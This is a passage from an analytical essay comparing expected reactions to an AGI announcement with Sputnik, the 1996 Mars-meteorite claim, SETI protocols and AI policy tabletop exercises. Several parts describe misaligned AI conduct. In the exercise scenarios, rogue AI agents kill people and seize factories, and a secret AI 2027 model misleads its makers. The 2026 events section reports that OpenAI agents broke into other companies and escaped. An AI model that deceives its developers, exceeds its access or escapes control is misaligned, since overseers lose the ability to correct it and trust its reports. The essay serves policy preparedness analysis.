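Many people in Washington then used R1 to argue for what they already wanted. Advocates of export controls said the United States should sell China fewer chips, while their opponents replied that DeepSeek had learned to manage with less because of the controls. In March OpenAI cited DeepSeek when asking the government to protect its right to train models on copyrighted material and to shield it from state laws. These reactions resemble the response to Sputnik in the autumn of 1957.

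The government's actions resemble those of 1958 much less. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April the administration restricted sales of an Nvidia chip designed for Chinese customers, but in July it agreed to let them resume. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that month, encouraged developers to release open models, perhaps partly in response to DeepSeek. But Trump had ordered the plan on 23 January, before most politicians had heard of R1. Congress created no agency comparable to NASA.

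The contrast is sharpest in science funding. After Sputnik, Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget in one year, from $40 million to $134 million. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, although Congress later rejected most of the cut.

"Sputnik moment" is a fair description of the alarm over R1, but R1 had less effect on government policy than Sputnik did, for several reasons. American companies were still slightly ahead and had already planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so it was less obvious what a new public programme would add. The obvious proposals also contradicted each other, whereas in 1958 hardly anyone argued that the country should train fewer scientists. And DeepSeek did not follow R1 with a second shock within a month, as the Soviet Union had followed Sputnik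 with Laika's flight.

### Belief, surprise and the power to act

Almost everybody believed the news of Sputnik at once, because anyone with a suitable radio could hear its signal. People doubted whether the Soviets also had a usable missile, and the signal could not prove that they did. If a rival country announced AGI, even a convincing demonstration might leave similar doubts, because it would not show how many copies the country could run or what its army could do with them.

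The launch surprised experts less than the public. A Soviet scientist had told a conference in Washington that week that his country was "on the eve" of launching a satellite. Eisenhower's officials had also expected the launch but were surprised by the reaction, according to notes published with Dulles's *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957). Ordinary people could do little about Sputnik except look for it in the sky, and after two months only about 4% of Americans had seen either of the two Soviet satellites. Congress and the White House had far more power to respond, but took most of a year to do so, even with proposals ready.

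## Announcements of life beyond Earth, and experiments on how people would take them

In November 2013 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a talk about AI to a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought "pandemonium" would be far too weak a word for the reaction, but that the response to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI had been underwhelming. He later turned this into an exchange of emails, which he reprints in *Human Compatible*. The aliens write to the United Nations that they are coming, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. *Stephen Hawking*, a 2014 article in the Independent that Russell wrote with Hawking and two other physicists, has an earlier version in which humanity promises to leave the lights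 on.

The comparison is attractive because in both cases people would have to deal with something that may be cleverer than they are and may not share their aims. Russell pointed out that people have some say over AI, which is an important difference, but he offered no evidence that news of aliens would cause pandemonium. In 2013, experts disagreed about whether superintelligence would come at all, so some of the calm that bothered him was probably disbelief. A message from aliens with an arrival date would be much harder to dismiss than forecasts of superintelligence were then.

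Nobody has received a message from life beyond Earth. The closest real case is a claim about microbes that had died more than three billion years earlier.

### The rock from Mars

On 7 August 1996 NASA announced that a meteorite from Mars might contain fossils. The geologist Roberta Score had found the rock, ALH84001, in Antarctica in 1984, and scientists took it for a piece of an asteroid until 1993. A team led by David McKay of NASA's Johnson Space Center then found four possible traces of life in it:

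- globules of carbonate, a mineral that often forms in water
- organic molecules of a kind that decaying microbes leave behind, though car exhaust contains them too
- tiny magnetic crystals like those that some bacteria make
- worm-like shapes about a hundred times smaller than the smallest known bacteria

The team accepted that none of these was conclusive alone, but argued that together they pointed to life. The strength of this argument depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose each clue is three times as likely if microbes once lived in the rock than if none did. Four independent clues would then favour life by 3⁴, or 81 to 1, but only by 3 to 1 if a single chemical process produced all four.

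The team hid its progress even from NASA's headquarters. According to the historian Steven Dick, in *History*, its members expected officials in Washington to leak the story and worried that other groups with samples of the same meteorite would publish first. But Leonard David, a reporter for the trade paper *Space News*, ran a short item about it on Monday 5 August. By Tuesday evening two of the three big American television networks were leading with the story, although they had no pictures and hardly any facts. NASA moved its press conference forward by more than a week. The Space Review's *The greatest story on planet Mars* adds that McKay was on holiday with a broken pager and learned of the press conference when he rang his office.

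Much of the story had been public since March 1995, when the team described the organic molecules at a conference and newspapers in Houston, San Francisco and London reported them. The story became world news only after *Science*, a leading journal, accepted a paper that went further and suggested fossils.

President Clinton spoke on the White House lawn at 1:15 that afternoon (Clinton, 1996, *Remarks on the Possible Discovery of Life on Mars*). He said that other scientists must confirm the finding, but that if confirmed it would be one of science's "most stunning insights into our universe". He asked NASA to arrange further review and Vice President Al Gore to organise a meeting on the future of the space programme. Reporters then asked him about abortion and his tie.

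NASA had invited a sceptic, the ancient-microbe expert William Schopf, to its press conference, and he explained on stage, alongside the team, why he was not convinced. This did little to calm the coverage. Science Focus' *Life on Mars* reports that NASA staff counted more than a thousand broadcast stories in the first week, and that almost a million people had looked at the paper online within days. One of the laboratories involved had to take down its website temporarily after religious fundamentalists complained that its research contradicted the Bible.

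### How the claim faded

Specialists doubted the claim from the start. Scientific American quoted Derek Sears, the editor of a journal on meteorites, who thought non-biological explanations were much more likely. Cowen's *Searching for Life in a Martian Meteorite* (1996) reported that by December the dispute had grown, with new evidence on both sides. Public excitement faded long before scientists agreed. Science Musings' *Just show us the life* (1997), a newspaper column from the following June, described a period of wild enthusiasm after which things had settled down.

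Everett Gibson, one of the team's leaders, had expected to know for sure in about two years. After that time, Recer's *Life On Mars* found that hardly anyone outside the team believed the claim, though nobody had disproved it and the team had answered each objection. Richard Zare, a chemist on the team, did not know of anyone who had changed their mind.

Better evidence came in 2022 from a study led by Andrew Steele. It concluded that reactions between water and rock had made the organic molecules without life, according to NASA's *An Update from ALH84001*. The study, *Organic synthesis associated with serpentinization and carbonation on early Mars*, found the molecules beside magnetic crystals that had formed during the same reactions. At least two of the four clues therefore probably had a common cause, which makes the combined case for life much weaker. Benchmark results can mislead in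 the same way, because one improvement, such as a better memory, may raise an AI's score on several tests.

The claim still had lasting effects. On 11 December 1996 Gore spent more than three hours discussing it with scientists, theologians and a journalist. Dick, who was there, left worried that nobody was prepared for a real discovery. NASA's Mars budget increased substantially, and in 1998 the agency founded an institute for astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* connects that decision to the public interest the meteorite had aroused. An announcement of AGI that experts later reject could likewise lead to new agencies and budgets that outlast it.

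### Three studies of how people react

*How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues, 2018) studied in three ways how people react to news of life beyond Earth. The researchers used software that calculates the percentage of words in a text that express positive or negative feelings, or refer to rewards or risks.

The researchers began with 15 news articles, seven of them about the Martian meteorite. The others covered a star that dims strangely and a group of Earth-like planets. Next, they recruited about 500 Americans online and asked them to imagine that scientists had just announced the discovery of microbes beyond Earth. Participants described how they would react and how humanity would. Finally, 256 other people read a real *New York Times* article about the meteorite, with its date removed, and wrote their reactions. A comparison group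 of 249 read about the creation of a synthetic cell in a laboratory in 2010.

| Text | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about the meteorite | 1.45% | 0.62% |
| Own reaction to an imagined discovery | 5.14% | 1.32% |
| Humanity's reaction to an imagined discovery | 3.81% | 2.97% |
| Reaction after reading about the meteorite | 4.69% | 0.52% |
| Reaction after reading about the synthetic cell | 5.10% | 2.01% |

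Positive words were more common than negative ones every time, and words about reward were more common than words about risk. Kwon and colleagues saw one apparent exception in the imagined case, where they took the answers to two rating questions to mean that people saw more risk than reward. But the paper prints the scale with 1 as "strongly agree", and the average was 2.52 for excitement about rewards and 4.00 for concern about risks. If the printed scale is right, people were more excited than concerned, which is consistent with the words they used.

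Counting words is a crude way to measure feelings, since "I am not happy" contains a positive word. The participants were also all American, and about half leaned liberal. The result is probably right about the general mood, but I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages.

The difference between how people expect to react and how they expect others to react is more useful for thinking about AGI. Positive words led negative ones by 3.8 percentage points when people described their own reaction, but by only 0.8 points when they described humanity's. Someone who feels calm about AGI may still join a bank run if they expect everyone else to be frightened. Officials may also wrongly expect panic, as they often do in disasters.

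### Do imagined reactions predict real ones?

The study also allows a rough test of whether people can predict their own reactions. After reading the article, people used 4.2 percentage points more positive than negative words, close to the 3.8 points when people imagined their reactions. Kwon and colleagues' standardised measure, which accounts for how much answers vary, shows a somewhat weaker effect among the readers (0.80, compared with 1.07). People therefore seem to have predicted their own reactions fairly well but to have been much too gloomy about everyone else's.

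This is a lenient test, however. The two groups consisted of different people, and being paid a dollar to read an old article is not much like hearing the news on the day it broke. Some readers may have recognised the story and known that the claim had failed. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are not very good at predicting their feelings. Their participants also wrote their responses within minutes, so the study could not have detected the loss of interest that followed the real announcement within a year.

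The study did not measure behaviour. A survey about an imagined AGI might therefore give a fair idea of people's first feelings, but it would be a poor guide to whether they would sell shares, save more or drop out of university.

### What astronomers have agreed to do

Astronomers have had a written plan for announcing alien intelligence since 1989. Dick's history describes two episodes from the 1960s that show why they might want one. In late 1967, Jocelyn Bell and Antony Hewish at Cambridge recorded radio pulses so regular that for about three weeks they seriously considered an alien sender. They kept quiet, found a similar source in another part of the sky, and realised they had discovered a new kind of star, the pulsar. Soviet astronomers, by contrast, held a crowded press conference about a varying radio source that others later identified as a quasar, a very bright and distant natural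 object.

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989) asks a discoverer to take four main steps:

1. Verify that alien intelligence is the most plausible explanation before saying anything in public.
2. Tell the other observers who have joined the declaration, so that they can check from other sites, and inform the national authorities.
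3. Once the evidence looks credible, inform astronomers worldwide and the UN Secretary-General, then announce the discovery openly and share the data. The discoverer may make the first public announcement.
4. Send no reply until international consultations have taken place.

In 1995, the academy's committee on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) prepared a supplement on replies, the *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. It proposed consultations through the UN that any interested country could join. The committee shortened the main declaration in 2010 and began another revision in 2022, mainly because of social media and new ways of searching. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* that they invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft in August 2025 and got 30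 responses.

The new version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dates from 1 June 2026. It asks for checks by more than one organisation with different instruments, and no longer tells discoverers to alert a list of fellow parties. Discoverers do not have to disclose these checks until they have confirmed the signal, though they may need to speak earlier to stop rumours. If a candidate they have reported turns out to be false, they should promptly say so. The declaration also asks institutions to protect their researchers' safety, and it says more firmly than before that consultations about a reply should go through the UN.

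*#FoundThem* (2016) had taken almost the opposite approach to secrecy, proposing that scientists publish a candidate signal and all the data immediately, with a warning to assume a natural or human cause until somebody proved otherwise. This would cause more false alarms but reduce the harm from a leak like the one in 1996.

None of this is binding, and the declaration does not cover microbes, so it would not have applied to ALH84001.

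### Which steps would work for AGI

A company could adopt the verification step fairly easily. Before announcing AGI, it could let several outside organisations test the system in different ways, much as the expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft might have done. It could also follow NASA and invite a sceptic to speak at the announcement, which would have answered Marcus's complaint that only enthusiasts got early access to Astra. A promise to withdraw a mistaken claim would help too, but only if the company had defined AGI. OpenAI quickly withdrew a mathematical manuscript in October because of a sign error, but such a mistake is much easier to admit than a wrong opinion about a "fuzzy" term.

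Telling other observers is much harder when they are competitors. Anyone with a suitable telescope can point it at the same star, but an AGI runs on its developer's computers, so outsiders can check it only if the developer gives them access. Rival companies would be the most motivated to find faults, but advance notice would also help them prepare their own launches. McKay's team kept quiet for fear of losing credit, even though it had no product to sell, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would be even more reluctant to share its results. Government laboratories or independent testers could check the claim instead, though they might have less reason to look hard for mistakes.

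A company would also have to publish less than astronomers do. It could release its test results, including failures, but not the model's weights, because anyone who obtained them could run the system.

The rule against replying depends on delay doing little harm. If a signal comes from fifty light years away, a reply takes fifty years to arrive, so a year of consultation hardly matters. The equivalent for AGI would be to consult other countries before releasing the system or using it to build a better one. A year is a very long time in AI development, since Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 had almost gone within months. No company is likely to wait that long unless its rivals have to wait as well.

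Wisian and Traphagan warned that countries could fight to monopolise contact with aliens, and recommended that observatories have security like that of nuclear plants. *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) argues that a monopoly would require an unlikely combination of circumstances. For example, the message would have to be intelligible and contain science advanced enough for a country to dominate the world with it, but simple enough to use quickly. Wright and colleagues compare receiving advanced alien science to giving medieval scholars a textbook on nuclear weapons. They recommend openness instead, because heavy security could itself convince governments that there was something worth seizing.

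Their reply is persuasive about aliens but much less so about AGI. An AGI would already run on human computers and answer in human languages, and its owner could keep it from others for a while. Tight security around its weights therefore makes sense, though it may alarm rival countries in the way Wright and colleagues fear.

### Microbes do not compete for jobs

The cheerful reactions to ALH84001 are a poor guide to AGI, because nobody stood to lose a job, a company or a war over Martian fossils. The synthetic cell in Kwon and colleagues' study is a somewhat better comparison, because people made it and could misuse it. Readers of the article about the cell used about four times as many negative words, and about four times as many words about risk, as readers of the Martian article, though their reactions were still positive overall. The cell did not threaten anyone's salary either, so people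 could react considerably worse to news of AGI.

Intelligent aliens would be closer to what Russell had in mind, but there is little evidence of how people would react to them. ASU News' *The future of humans' relationship with space and alien life* (2018) reports an unpublished analysis by Michael Varnum, one of Kwon's co-authors, of articles about whether the interstellar object 'Oumuamua might be a spaceship. The language was again more positive than negative. But the articles discussed a remote possibility about an object that was already leaving the solar system, which is very different from being told that aliens are coming.

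In August 1996 much of the public was ready to believe in the Martian fossils, but many specialists were not. The claim surprised people even though newspapers had reported some of the evidence a year earlier. Hardly anyone apart from NASA and the politicians who funded it could act on the news, or needed to, which probably helps explain why interest faded before the scientific dispute ended. Interest in an AGI announcement might fade just as fast, but it would probably return whenever the system took over work in another occupation.

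## Exercises in which officials act out the arrival of AGI

In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts act out the response to an invented crisis and have to choose what to do, whereas people in the studies of extraterrestrial life only described how they would feel about a discovery. The research institute RAND has run hundreds of exercises about advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

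### How an exercise runs

A RAND session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. A facilitator chairs the meeting as national security adviser. Each player represents a post, such as treasury secretary, but doesn't have to imitate whoever holds it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of such an exercise. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, argue over options that their imaginary staff have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players meet again. Afterwards they judge their decisions, and some groups also discuss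 what the government could have done before the crisis. Analysts compare the notes from several runs to see which questions divided the players and what the players wished they had.

The second turn is the same whatever the players recommended in the first. This makes groups easier to compare, but nobody learns whether a recommendation would have worked.

RAND first used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, put 239 officials, officers, congressional staff, analysts and journalists through one or more of four simulated crises. Groups advised the president on the day a nuclear crisis began and again on the day after somebody used a weapon. They then went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, to look for policies that might have prevented the crisis. RAND's *Strategic Information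 Warfare* describes a later use of the method to study attacks on information systems.

Millot and his colleagues considered using a questionnaire instead, but thought percentages would suggest more precision than their hand-picked sample could support. They claimed only to have found the main schools of thought in Washington. Players in the Soviet exercise discussed the possibility that Ukraine would want American security guarantees before giving up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in return for written assurances. The players didn't need much foresight to raise this possibility, because Ukraine was already asking for guarantees before the study came out.

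### RAND's invented AGI crises

By autumn 2025 RAND had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times, according to Girven, one of the researchers involved. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how six groups played Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the Astra claim. Players first learned from intelligence reports that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for direct support.

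The players had to judge whether China could meet its deadline and whether the company had really built AGI. They wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Many recommended helping American developers with investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to skip its normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI safety than about falling behind China would have given up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. How much time players thought they had depended partly on how they defined AGI, so their definitions affected the policies they favored during the two-hour game.

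The Robot Insurgency exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The government cannot tell who is responsible. A week later, it learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. Fifty people played in four groups; 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts.

Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on who they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down computer networks. They could hardly do both at once, so they looked for measures that made sense either way, such as protecting power and water systems.

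All four groups wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, backups for essential services, and a back channel for talking to China about rogue AI. Two groups worried about public panic and disagreed over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Research on real disasters suggests these two groups had more reason to worry about shortages than about stampedes.

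RAND published further exercises in 2026. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 people in ten groups responded to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus that AI had designed. Participants disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better early warning of outbreaks, which would also help against natural diseases.

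*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded FlowGPT, an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. Restricting the model meant admitting a failure and hurting a company the government had publicly backed. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

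The European players could not reliably test FlowGPT themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to disclose. They also lacked agreed criteria for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Interest in such exercises extends beyond Washington. Canada's government had co-hosted a full-day exercise with the think tank CIGI in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

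### Games in which the players' moves matter

Players can change what happens next in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s. Two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team commits to only two policy actions, so it has to neglect something. It also divides its research effort among AI technologies. Teams make these decisions without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then works out the combined results, considering each team's budget and military, diplomatic and cyber power. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

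*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races to build advanced AI tended to destabilise the imagined world, and companies' interests often clashed with those of governments. Teams made international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could completely change the direction of a game.

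These results are less surprising than they look, because the game starts with competitors in something like a race and is partly meant to make players more aware of catastrophic risks. The paper also relies on the reflections of three senior facilitators, and several of its authors helped create the game. The paper is more informative about agreements, since players can choose almost any policy and nothing forces them to negotiate.

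The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit organisation behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has run its own exercise more than 30 times. The project's *About Us* page says the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Participants have included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The exercise begins in April 2027, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

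Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen in every game, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in world war. In some games, governments do so little that the leading company ends up with most of the power. The scenario drew on more than a dozen earlier exercises, and players now start from the middle of its story, so a game that turns out like the scenario is only weak evidence that the scenario is realistic.

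The project chose the starting date partly because it thought major government intervention was unlikely before anyone had automated AI research engineering. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 looks like a counterexample. Claude was already writing most of the company's code by then, but that is still some way from doing a research engineer's whole job.

### What AI 2027 predicted, and what happened first

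In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, a fictional company called OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027. It releases a cheap model to the public but keeps a more capable one for itself. Competitors that have fallen behind call for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports the company. Investors put large sums into AI start-ups, and companies almost stop hiring programmers. People disagree about what has happened, with enthusiasts celebrating and sceptics listing what the new model cannot do.

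The strongest public reaction comes three months later, when a leaked memo suggests that OpenBrain's secret model is misleading its makers. A fifth of Americans now name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The story then has two endings. If the committee doesn't slow development, AI eventually kills almost everyone. If it does, the president uses the Defense Production Act to concentrate American computing power at OpenBrain.

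September 2026 was like the imagined July in several ways. OpenAI had a stronger model than the one it was selling, commentators could not agree on whether Astra was AGI, and the president refused to slow development. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also correctly expected that a claim of AGI would start an argument about definitions.

But OpenBrain makes a plain announcement and sells a cheap product, whereas Brockman hedged and Astra cost far more than its predecessor. In the story, only the companies that are losing want a slowdown, but nine days after the real launch, OpenAI's chief executive joined his competitors in calling for one. Some of the most alarming information also came from the developers' own disclosures rather than leaks.

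The public was also less concerned about AI than it is in the scenario. In the spring 2026 poll of American voters, only 6% put AI among their top two issues, although that was before Astra and the question was different. The scenario includes a protest by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, but the real protests that autumn were small.

None of this refutes the scenario. In December 2026 its AGI announcement was still seven months away, and the scenario has AI greatly accelerate AI research before then. Kokotajlo and Lifland also explain in a footnote that the story is roughly the single most likely course of events, while their team's median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

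### Players and real officials

The events of 2026 allow a rough check on the problems that players kept running into.

| Problem in the exercises | Where it came up | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to verify a developer's claims | Two Moonshots, European exercises | American officials tested Astra before its launch, but for hacking ability |
| Hard to shut down dangerous AI | Robot Insurgency | One letter led Anthropic to switch off two models |
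| Hard to tell who launched an AI attack | Robot Insurgency | OpenAI itself disclosed in July that its agents had broken into other companies |
| No back channel to China about rogue AI | Robot Insurgency | The two countries announced a channel for AI incidents in September |
| Agreements between rivals are fragile | Intelligence Rising | A reported promise on military decisions appeared in no written statement |

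Real officials found some of these problems easier than the players did. Anthropic could withdraw its models quickly because they ran on computers it controlled, and OpenAI knew whose agents had escaped. Officials would have neither advantage with an AI that had copied itself around the world, or with an open-weight model like the one in the European exercises. The incident channel is close to what RAND's players asked for, but there is no evidence that the exercises led to it.

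Verification remained difficult, as the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards showed. The European Commission gained the power to evaluate models a month after Shamir and colleagues published their report, but it also needs enough skilled staff to use that power.

Players and officials both felt pressure to support AI companies as well as restrict them. Most of the help that Two Moonshots players suggested would have sped up American AI. The real government restricted Anthropic in June, rejected calls for a general slowdown in September and did not nationalise any developer. President Trump insisted on winning the AI race while opening a dialogue with China, two policies that the players tended to treat as alternatives.

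The exercises were least realistic about procedure. In RAND's exercises, players representing every important department argue until they have a recommendation, whereas the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic without a review by other departments. The players who wanted to skip normal procedures came closer to how a government in a hurry would behave than the format did.

### Few players, a chosen shock and nothing to lose

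Even a unanimous result from a handful of groups is weak evidence. Suppose only half of all possible groups would ask for a back channel to China. The chance that four randomly chosen groups would all ask for one is still

0.5⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

RAND did not choose its players at random either. It mainly invited people whose work involved AI or national security, then added others who had shown an interest in AI or been recommended. An official who thinks AGI is marketing is less likely to accept an invitation, so the exercises probably exaggerate how seriously a government would take an announcement. In one Robot Insurgency group, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, who may not argue the way a cabinet secretary would.

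The designers also decide what goes wrong. Smith and colleagues emphasised loss of control because its consequences could be so large, even though they did not know how it might happen. This is a sensible way to prepare for a disaster, but a simulated meeting about 26 deaths is a poor guide to how officials would respond to an executive's opinion at a press briefing. Hardly any politicians responded publicly to Brockman, but players who have gathered for a crisis meeting can't easily decide that the news doesn't deserve one.

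Players do not risk losing an election, a job or a court case, so they may recommend a shutdown, or a compromise with China, more readily than they would if they had to defend it on television. When the heads of real AI companies endorsed slower development, customers sued them within a week. The European exercises came closer to real politics by making the troublesome developer a company that the government had funded, but no player had actually spent the money.

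Most of the exercises also have no role for workers who might lose their jobs. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses interviews, earlier research and five exercises to study what businesses and civil society could do. It recommends that employers, unions and charities plan for retraining and help people move to other work, because governments are unlikely to manage the effects of AI in time by themselves.

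Exercises can be much better at finding weaknesses than at predicting behaviour. In 2019 the American health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about a flu pandemic that began in China. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and found that the country would run short of medical equipment. Both problems appeared again when Covid arrived a few months later, because the government had not fixed them in time. Girven likewise says RAND's AGI series aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

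Exercises can reveal little about surprise, since the players arrive expecting bad news. They usually can't show whether officials would believe an announcement either, because the players learn most of what they need to know from a briefing. Two Moonshots is more useful for studying belief because its players had to decide whether to trust the company. They had to advise the president before anyone could check the company's claim, and those who expected the first AGI to bring a lasting advantage were the least willing to wait.
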